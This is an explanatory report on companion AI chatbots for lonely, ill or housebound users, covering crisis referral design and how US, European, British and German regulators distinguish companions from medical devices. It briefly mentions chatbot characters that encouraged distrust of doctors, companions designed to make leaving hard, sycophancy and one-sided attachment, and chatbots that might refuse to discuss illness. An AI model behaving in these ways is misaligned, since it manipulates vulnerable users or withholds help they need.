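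A developer's written guidelines may also affect whether its model raises a problem the user hasn't asked about. Peart and colleagues note that under Anthropic's guidelines, Claude should volunteer information a user would want, whereas OpenAI's Model Spec barred models from overriding what the user had asked for. This difference might explain part of the gap between the companies' models, but the study can't show that it does. OpenAI has reorganised the Model Spec since the tests.

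### Nobody to call, and months on a waiting list

One hypothetical user is a man with nerve pain who lives alone and has outlived his close friends. His doctor referred him to a pain clinic in April. One night in November he tells a chatbot, "I can't keep doing this."

"Please talk to a friend or a professional" would be nearly useless to him, because he has no friend to call and he asked for professional help seven months ago. His position is not unusual. Peart and colleagues cite an estimate that England's waiting lists for mental health care held 1.7 million people in 2025. In a survey they also cite, 42% of community mental health patients said they got worse while waiting. *Between Help and Harm* reports that nearly half the world's people live in countries with fewer than one psychiatrist per 100,000 inhabitants.

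A referral is useful if it leads the user to help that they can reach in time and that the chatbot can't provide. It amounts to a refusal if the chatbot offers it instead of engaging with what the user wrote, especially if the conversation then ends. A crisis number sent alone may come across as a way of getting rid of the user. It could save their life if the chatbot first asks what they mean, then sends the number with an offer to keep talking while they get through.

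Companies have a reason to prefer the first kind. Peart and colleagues point out that a developer can set a policy for replying to explicit statements of suicidal intent, test it and defend it afterwards. Judging whether a lonely man needs a crisis line or help with a letter to his clinic is harder to standardise.

Some referrals can still help despite a long wait. His doctor may be able to change his medication before the clinic sees him, and the clinic may have a cancellation list. If he might act on suicidal thoughts tonight, the chatbot should direct him to emergency help even if he says he doesn't want it.

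### An adult's choice

An adult who knows what the chatbot is and prefers it to television is entitled to that preference. Nobody interrupts an adult who has been reading a novel for three hours to say that the characters are invented. Illness already takes many decisions away from people, and a companion that keeps questioning how they spend their evenings takes away another.

Some choices are less free than they look. A companion may be designed to make leaving hard, or a person may have repeatedly tried and failed to stop using it. Someone in a crisis may refuse help they would have wanted a week earlier. These are reasons to protect a particular person at a particular time, but being ill or lonely is not enough of a reason on its own.

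The protection should also be no more restrictive than necessary. A label that says "AI" barely restricts anyone, but a forced lockout could leave a housebound woman alone with her pain, and no trial has shown that cutting isolated adults off from a companion AI makes them better off. Developers should therefore let adult users set their own time limits. A woman who keeps losing sleep could tell her companion in the afternoon to stop asking questions after eleven at night, and could still talk to it if the pain woke her.

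However, users shouldn't be able to switch off the crisis response. Someone could die if the chatbot fails to ask about suicide, whereas an unnecessary question is only briefly irritating. Users can still decline to call anyone, and the chatbot should respect that and keep talking to them, without pretending the danger has passed.

### When someone forgets it is a machine

This reasoning assumes that the person can remember that they are talking to an AI. A woman with dementia may hear the notice and, half an hour later, believe that the voice on her tablet is her sister. A reminder every three hours won't fix that, and each one could upset her as if she were hearing it for the first time.

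New York's rule makes no exception for her, so she should still get the notice. In California she might not get one, because the duty depends on whether a reasonable person would be misled, and she may be misled when most people wouldn't be.

If a user mistakes the chatbot for her sister Margaret, it should never claim to be Margaret. She might tell it something meant only for her sister, or wait up for a visit it had seemed to promise. But it doesn't have to correct her every time she uses the name. It could say, "I'm the talking helper on your tablet. I'd love to hear about Margaret", and let her continue. If she asks whether it is a real person, it should say no, briefly and kindly. A device that looks like a machine, or a large label beside the screen, can show her what it is without her having to remember.

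A phone number may be of little use to her in an emergency. Someone should arrange a contact in advance, ideally while she can still say whom she trusts, and check from time to time whether her conversations with the companion AI upset her.

### A graded referral

The tests suggest a five-step procedure. It borrows from gatekeeper training, which Nepal and colleagues suggest as a model for chatbots. This training teaches members of the public to raise the subject of suicide openly, encourage someone at risk to get help and connect them with someone who can provide it. Researchers have not tested the whole procedure in a companion AI.

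| Step | What the chatbot does | With the man on the waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Considers signs from several conversations together | He has slept badly all week and has stopped mentioning his garden |
| Ask | Finds out what he means before choosing a response | "Do you mean the waiting, or are you thinking about ending your life?" |
| Offer a specific contact | Names one service or person he can reach, and asks what might get in the way | A crisis line that takes texts, or a message to his doctor about the pain |
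| Stay | Keeps talking while he decides or makes contact | "I can stay here while you text them" |
| Follow up | Asks later what happened | "Did the surgery ring you back?" |

A companion AI needs memory across conversations to detect harm, because the signs may appear weeks apart. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a commentary on chatbot safety, argues that risk often develops over days or weeks, and lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from people among the less obvious harms. For someone with a long illness, the AI should look for changes from their own usual state.

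Asking about suicide is safer than calculating a risk score. A review, *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment*, found that chatbots judged very low and very high suicide risk adequately but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between. Clinicians struggle with this too. Peart and colleagues cite figures on 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At the last contact, staff had judged 88% of them to be at low or no immediate risk.

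If a user says they are in immediate danger, the chatbot should tell them to call emergency services at once, without building up to it gradually. If they are thinking about suicide but refuse to call a crisis line, it should ask what puts them off and suggest another source of help that avoids that problem. It should return to the subject later in the conversation, even if the user has moved on to something else. If the user was only talking about waiting for the clinic, the chatbot should offer help with the clinic once, and not again unless something changes.

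Listing options in every reply would be a mistake. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a simulated user who had dropped out of college and was thinking about suicide wrote "I don't want a hotline slogan" but also didn't want to be left alone. A small model still added structured advice to every turn and lost marks for it.

Some products may also alert another person. In *Co-design of a single session intervention chatbot for people on waitlists*, people with eating disorders who helped design the chatbot wanted it to tell users at the start if it would alert services such as their doctor. The psychologists wanted it to say at the start that it was not a crisis service. Both are good rules for companions, partly because a user who discovers a secret alert may not confide in the companion again.

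Following up shows whether a referral helped. If a man says his GP surgery never rang back, the referral has given him a second service to wait for. The chatbot should help him try again that morning or find someone else who will answer.

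## How regulators separate a companion from a treatment

No health regulator has to examine a chatbot sold as a companion before it goes on sale, even if it does work that clinics also do, such as asking a man whether he is thinking about suicide and staying in the conversation while he texts a crisis line. If the maker sells the same software as a treatment for nerve pain, it needs evidence that the treatment works, labelling that states who shouldn't use it, and a way to report harm.

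### One chatbot, three slogans

Regulators separate a companion from a treatment by its intended use, the purpose its maker gives it. US regulators infer this purpose from the maker's claims, labelling and advertising, and from the product's design and how it reaches customers. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's policy *General Wellness* (2026), a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or functions of the body.

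Imagine a company that sells one companion chatbot under three different slogans.

| Slogan | Likely status in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "A friend who listens" | Not a medical device | It names no disease and promises no effect on the body |
| "Helps you manage stress" | A general wellness product | Stress management is on the FDA's list of wellness claims |
| "Reduces chronic pain" | A medical device | It promises to treat a medical condition |

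The chatbot's replies could be identical in all three cases. If the company put all the slogans on one web page, "reduces chronic pain" would take the product outside the wellness policy, which covers only products intended solely for wellness uses.

Software described as "a friend who listens" does not meet the FDA's definition of a device. The description is not a wellness claim either, because the FDA's list of wellness subjects includes weight, fitness, sleep, stress and self-esteem, but not friendship or loneliness. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper, recognises falling outside the device definition as a separate way for software to escape the rules. Software that "makes you less lonely" would probably be treated the same way, since loneliness is not a disease, but software that "treats the depression that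 comes with being alone" would not.

### What the wellness policy allows

The FDA issued its current wellness policy on 6 January 2026. The policy rests on a 2016 law in which Congress excluded software from the definition of a medical device if it is meant to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The FDA doesn't intend to check whether products that qualify under the policy are devices, or to enforce the rules for devices. Their makers can skip registration, premarket review, quality-system rules and injury reporting.

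The FDA's policy sets out the test as a series of questions, which come down to these:

1. Do the claims concern only general health, with no mention of a disease? If so, go to question 3.
2. If the claims do mention a disease, do experts generally accept that healthy habits matter for it, and does the maker use the wording "may help to reduce the risk of" or "may help living well with"? If not, the policy doesn't apply.
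3. Is the product low risk? It must not pierce the skin or sit inside the body, and it must not use a technology that could endanger people without specific controls.

The stress slogan passes the first question. The pain slogan fails the first and second, but the company could rewrite it as "teaches relaxation skills which, as part of a healthy lifestyle, may help living well with chronic pain." The FDA gives an almost identical claim as an example of acceptable wording for software that coaches people with migraine in breathing and relaxation. The company would still have to show that experts accept the link between such habits and chronic pain. If it could, it would not need a clinical trial for the reworded claim.

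The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that the two kinds of wellness software differ in legal status. Software that never mentions a disease falls outside the definition of a device. Software with the "living well" wording gets enforcement discretion, meaning the FDA chooses not to enforce rules that may apply. The FDA could therefore regulate the second kind more strictly by changing its own policy, but would need a new law to do the same for the first.

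The third question gives a regulator worried about companions the best grounds to intervene. A chatbot that misses a suicidal message can endanger someone, although all the FDA's examples of risky products involve physical dangers such as lasers, needles and electrical stimulation. The FDA also tells makers to consider whether it already regulates products of the same type, as it does with computer-based therapy. But the policy never mentions chatbots. Its new material mostly concerns wearable sensors, and the law firm Honigman concludes in *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* that the policy is not a wholesale revision of the old one.

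Patients can easily misread the description of a pain companion as a wellness app. The description reflects how the maker words its advertising, and the policy states that a product's inclusion doesn't show that it is safe or effective.

### What a digital therapeutic has to show

A digital therapeutic is software that treats or manages a medical condition and that regulators classify as a device. In the US, a maker can bring one to market by three main routes.

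| Route | When it applies | What the maker must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is as safe and effective as the earlier one | Motivista |
| De Novo | The device is new in kind and carries low or moderate risk | Its benefits outweigh its risks, given controls that the FDA sets for the whole category | RelieVRx |
| Premarket approval | The device carries the highest risk | Its own scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness | Implanted pacemakers |

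A De Novo decision creates a category that later products can enter through 510(k), though a 510(k) can still require a trial. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) notes that the existing rules for digital therapeutics used alongside usual care require software validation, hazard analysis, specific labelling and well-controlled clinical trials.

In November 2021, the FDA authorised RelieVRx, then called EaseVRx, through De Novo as a virtual-reality treatment for chronic low back pain. Patients use a headset at home for one short session a day over eight weeks, learning breathing, attention and other skills from cognitive behavioural therapy. In the trial behind the decision, 179 adults used either this programme or a headset that showed two-dimensional films without the therapy. By the end, 66% of the treatment group reported that their pain had fallen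 by more than 30%, compared with 41% of the control group. About a fifth of participants found the headset uncomfortable, and about a tenth had motion sickness and nausea.

Without the control group, RelieVRx would have looked far more effective than it was. The label limits it to prescription use, alongside other treatment, in adults diagnosed with chronic low back pain.

Motivista is a smartphone app for the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation, loss of pleasure and withdrawal from other people. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026) dates its clearance to 30 July 2026, and its maker, Click Therapeutics, announced the clearance on 5 October. Doctors can prescribe it to adults whose hallucinations and delusions are stable, in addition to their usual outpatient care.

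*FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) describes the trial, in which symptoms improved over 16 weeks by 6.8 points with Motivista and by 4.2 points with a control app. The company presents this as a 62% relative improvement because the 2.6-point difference is 62% of 4.2. Patients with the control app also got 62% of the improvement that Motivista's patients did (4.2 ÷ 6.8). The effect size was small (0.36). The trial found no serious side effects from the treatment, and people used the app for about an hour a week.

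Companion AI would be harder to test in this way. Every RelieVRx patient gets the same 56 sessions, so later patients will receive the treatment that was tested in the trial. A generative chatbot writes new sentences for each user, and its maker may replace the underlying model twice a year.

After a medical device is released, its maker must report deaths and serious injuries to the FDA. Device law doesn't require anyone to collect such reports about a companion it doesn't cover, so a regulator might learn of a pattern of harm only from journalists or lawsuits.

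### An imaginary patient who refuses therapy

In November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what it would want from a therapy chatbot. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a test case in which a doctor prescribes a chatbot built on a large language model to a patient with major depression, for use alone at home. The patient has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software.

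The committee saw clear benefits, especially for people in rural areas. It also wanted a clinician to examine the patient first, since an illness such as a metabolic disorder can cause symptoms that look psychiatric. The clinician should also agree a plan in case the symptoms got worse. Members thought that a waiting list, the comparison used in the Therabot trial, might not be ideal. They wanted trials to count missed cases and adverse events, and to enrol people like those who would use the product. They also wanted the label to carry crisis information, warn about overuse, and make clear that the system is not a human therapist.

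The FDA then made the case harder by asking about selling the chatbot without a prescription, letting it diagnose depression on its own, and offering it to anyone who felt sad. Committee members were more comfortable with its use for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. They suggested that trials might need to show that a chatbot working alone does as well as one with human involvement, and they named unhealthy one-sided attachments among the risks. When the FDA asked about children with depression, the group fell silent. The chair, Ami Bhatt, told the agency, "Our committee is so concerned that we don't know what to say," Law360 reported.

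Bhatt had opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of widely available AI tools, but several public speakers raised them anyway. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. She said companions often act as mental health support without evidence that they are safe or effective. But Thomas Hull, a psychologist at Slingshot AI, which sells an app called Ash for stress and relationship problems, argued that existing policy already deals with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. He said Ash repeatedly tells users that it can't diagnose them.

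Diana Zuckerman, who leads the National Center for Health Research, thought the distinction was flawed because a vulnerable person can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A stress app's intended use would not change if a man downloaded it in June for trouble at work and still had it on his phone in November, when pain had kept him awake for a week and he no longer wanted to live.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

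The FDA next published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, on 18 August 2026. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. The paper's main idea is to judge risk on two scales, which Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes in detail. One scale runs from giving information, through directing the user to do something, to acting on the user's behalf. The other measures how much harm could follow if the user relied on a wrong answer.

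In the earlier blood-thinner case, "Blood thinners often cause bruising" gives information, while "With bruises like yours, most people would skip tonight's tablet" steers the man towards skipping a dose, even without a word such as "should". The FDA suggests that an answer becomes more directive as it becomes more specific and personal, whatever verbs it uses. The second reply would score high on both scales, because it is directive and following it could lead to a stroke. The FDA also notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such a reply any less directive, which is a problem for companies whose main safeguard is a disclaimer.

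Other parts of the paper fit companions well too:

- **Conversations that drift.** The FDA asks how to treat a long conversation that begins with information and ends in instructions.
- **Referral errors in both directions.** Sending too few people for care can delay treatment, while sending too many causes anxiety and wears away trust. A person in chronic pain whose chatbot keeps mistaking pain for depression would recognise the second problem.
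- **Exams for chatbots.** Makers could test the finished product on a set of skills, much as trainee clinicians take assessments, and then confirm the results with real or realistic patients.
- **Retesting after changes.** A maker could repeat the same tests whenever it altered the model, its instructions or its safety filters.

However, the FDA's paper applies only to software that already counts as a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't specify which functions count, and that formal policy may be months or years away. A companion maker who read the paper in August would have learned a lot about how the FDA might evaluate a device, but not whether its own product was one.

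The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and commenters disagreed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the two scales but asked the FDA to leave out tools that aren't legally devices. It warned that a framework that was too strict or too lax could delay useful products and discourage investment. In separate advice to the FDA, Stanford HAI recommended designing chatbots to avoid sycophancy and one-sided relationships. These are the most important faults in a companion, but most companions will never be reviewed by the FDA.

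### AI therapy for Medicare patients before authorisation

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on 20 November 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* adds that two companies have advertised an FDA designation that speeds up review. The designation doesn't guarantee authorisation, so patients shouldn't take it as a sign that the product works.

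Some patients can nevertheless receive AI therapy through a pilot called TEMPO, short for Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes. Under FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, a company may offer a device before authorisation if it does so within ACCESS, a new payment model in Medicare, the US public insurance for older and some disabled people. ACCESS makes recurring payments for managing a patient's condition and rewards better outcomes. The pilot works roughly like this:

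1. A company with a finished product asks the FDA not to enforce certain rules, such as review before sale.
2. The FDA checks that the product doesn't pose a potential for serious risk and that patients could reasonably be expected to benefit.
3. Patients use the product as part of outpatient treatment that a clinician supervises.
4. The company collects data on how patients fare and reports at intervals, for example every six months, on progress and any harm.
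5. The company eventually uses those data to apply for authorisation.

The eligible conditions include depression, anxiety and chronic musculoskeletal pain, so a therapeutic chatbot for back pain could apply. Of the first four participants, Dexcom and Cadence work on diabetes and high blood pressure, Limbic and SonderMind work on mental health, and none treats pain.

| | Limbic Unpacked | SonderMind Adjunctive Care Application |
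|---|---|---|
| Form | Telephone calls with an AI voice | Smartphone app |
| Use | Cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety or depression | Reducing anxiety and depression in adults, in addition to therapy or medication |
| Who should not use it | People with any of several listed conditions | People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder |
| Other limits | Users must speak English and have a telephone | Not a replacement for other treatment |

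These uses and exclusions, reported by MedTech Dive, are far narrower than those of any companion app. SonderMind excludes people with suicidal thoughts, but they can open Replika at any hour.

Supporters have a good argument about access. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic's calls last 20 minutes and work on a landline. A clinician reviews each patient's sessions, gets safety alerts and can take over. Older people seldom get therapy, and a housebound woman with weak hands may find a telephone easier to use than any app. Limbic's chief executive, Ross Harper, says that existing rules predate generative AI and that ACCESS pays so little that companies have to find cheaper ways of providing care. Limbic submitted more than 100 pages of documents, including nine peer-reviewed studies, so the FDA had evidence on which to base its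 choice.

The main objection is that patients get the treatment before anyone knows whether it works. FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the agency has not evaluated how effective the products are for these uses. Companies may also ask to be excused from the usual research rules on informed consent and ethics review. At the November 2025 meeting, the consumer group Public Citizen had already asked for at least two well-designed randomised trials of any therapy chatbot, possibly against a human therapist or medication, according to its newsletter *Worst Pills, Best Pills*. Its speaker, Michael Abrams, said that the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates the problems later, a criticism that also fits TEMPO, although he was not talking about it.

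Settling who is right will require good data. As with programmes for loneliness, measuring patients only before and after treatment would overstate its effect. In the Motivista trial, a before-and-after study would have shown an improvement of 6.8 points, although the app's advantage over the control app was only 2.6. The FDA asks for performance goals and a statistical plan, but its published list doesn't include a comparison group. Payment by results adds a further complication, because a company could earn more by enrolling people who would have recovered anyway than by enrolling a man who has had nerve pain and low mood for ten years.

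The pilot is still much better than leaving the same patients to a companion. A named clinician is responsible for them, the company has to report harm, and the FDA can withdraw its permission.

### Europe, Britain and Germany

The European Union also decides by purpose. Its Medical Device Regulation covers software that the maker intends for the diagnosis, treatment or alleviation of disease, and excludes software for general purposes or for lifestyle and well-being. The three slogans would therefore lead to much the same classifications in the EU as in the United States. The procedure differs because the EU has no central agency that reviews devices as the FDA does. Makers of the lowest-risk software declare that it complies, while software in the higher classes needs certification from an independent organisation called a notified body.

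In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency considers both what mental health software is for and what it does. Software must have a medical purpose to count as a medical device, and a program that uses a patient's answers to choose a treatment is more likely to qualify than a digital leaflet about depression. Fierce Healthcare reports that Limbic was the first maker of mental health AI to get a Class IIa certificate there, the lower of the two middle classes. In Britain, Limbic also sells Limbic Care, which it calls a clinical AI companion and which combines on-demand conversation with guided therapy exercises. A product can evidently be both a companion and a regulated treatment if its maker is willing to describe it as both.

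Since 2020, doctors in Germany have been able to prescribe listed health apps, which public insurers pay for. To be listed, an app must be a certified device and show a benefit to patients in a comparative study. An app with promising early data can be listed provisionally, normally for a year, while its maker runs the study. It loses its listing if the study doesn't show a benefit. TEMPO also lets patients use a product while its maker gathers evidence, but Germany's requirement for a comparison group makes it much more likely that the evidence will show whether the product works.

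### The most-used companions fall outside

The central objection to all these systems is that they regulate makers' claims rather than the chatbot behaviour that affects patients. Singh, Vecchione and colleagues argue in *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) that everyday use of chatbots makes the concept of intended use hard to apply. Their organisation, Data & Society, found that language models regularly function as mental health tools. Stanford SPIRALS's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support* cites a representative survey of 2,000 US adults in which 24% had used language models for mental health. By November 2025, the FDA had authorised fewer than 20 digital mental health devices, none of which used AI.

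It is also hard to say who is responsible for some claims. Character.AI has hosted a character called "Licensed trauma therapist". The name is plainly a medical claim, but users create many of the platform's characters, and a regulator would have to decide whether the company intends a claim that a user wrote. The Consumer Federation of America's *New Report Highlights Mental Health, Privacy Risks of AI Therapy Chatbots* (2026) describes tests of five therapist characters on the platform. Several encouraged negative attitudes towards medical professionals, which could easily persuade a patient who already feels that doctors don't believe her.

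A rule based on claims also discourages research that patients need. If a company tests whether its companion helps people with back pain stay active, finds that it does and advertises the result, its product becomes a medical device and the company must pay the costs of regulation. A rival that markets the same software as a friend, and never measures its effects, avoids those costs.

The intended-use rule stops companies from selling unproven cures to people in long-lasting pain, who will try almost anything. It also gives the FDA more room to act than the agency has used. Under US regulations, a company's knowledge that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose can count as evidence of intent. OpenAI has consulted mental health experts about distressed users, so it almost certainly knows it has them. But the purpose would still have to be medical. A widower who talks to ChatGPT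 about his wife every evening is not treating a disease, so device law would not cover that conversation even under the broadest reading of intended use.

Defenders of the present line reply that device rules would take useful tools away. The woman in Antalya who found a lump one evening learned from ChatGPT which hospital department to go to. If a general assistant were regulated as a device for every use people found for it, its maker would need evidence for back pain, grief, cancer worries and hundreds of other subjects, and would have to gather it again as the model changed. The easiest way to comply would be to refuse to discuss illness. This would matter less to people with a doctor and supportive family than to isolated people, who might have nowhere else to turn at one in the morning. Zuckerman also pointed out that the FDA lacks the staff to monitor even the products it authorises.

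This reply is a good argument against treating a general assistant entirely as a medical device. It is much weaker for a dedicated companion app, because the app has a narrower purpose and its maker can study its users. It also depends on the assumption that regulation must cover a whole product or none of it. The FDA already looks at software function by function, so it could examine a "pain coach" mode inside a general assistant and leave the rest alone.

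### Requirements that companions could borrow

Several of the requirements for medical devices could be applied to companion AI without the rest. The FDA has no authority to impose them on products that aren't devices, so legislatures would have to require them or companies would have to adopt them voluntarily. US legislatures have so far concentrated on reminders, crisis protocols and children.

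| Requirement for devices | A version for companions | What it would help to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Intended-use statement | A public statement of whom the companion suits and what it can't do | Patients taking company for treatment |
| Contraindications | Plain warnings for people at particular risk, such as those with mania or psychosis | A chatbot reinforcing false beliefs |
| Controlled trial | A comparison with another daily activity, with loneliness, human contact and daily functioning as outcomes | Credit for improvement that would have happened anyway |
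| Reports of harm | A public count of missed crises and of users who say they can't stop | Patterns that no single complaint reveals |
| Retesting after changes | The same set of long test conversations before every major update | A safe companion turning unsafe overnight |

Contraindications need the most adaptation. A doctor who prescribes Motivista can check whether a patient's psychosis is stable, but nobody checks who downloads a companion. A strict exclusion would also shut out people who have no other company. A warning, with more careful replies when a user shows signs of mania, would protect these people while letting them keep the companion.

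Reporting harm and retesting models would take little extra work, since companies already keep logs and run tests before they release a model. Both could also apply to general assistants, because neither requires naming a disease. The controlled trial is the most demanding item, and it makes sense only for products that companies market as companions or that very many people use that way.

Such trials are needed because there is little long-term evidence. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, notes that most of what is known about these chatbots comes from short studies or from the companies, and lists public funding for long-term studies among the options for Congress. The trials needn't be enormous. Social support programmes between people reduce loneliness by about 0.3 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb used earlier, a trial would need about 180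 people in each group (16 ÷ 0.3²), or 360 in total, to detect an equal effect. A company with millions of users could recruit that many in a few days. Finding 360 people who are housebound or in constant pain would take longer, and would probably need help from clinics and home nursing services.
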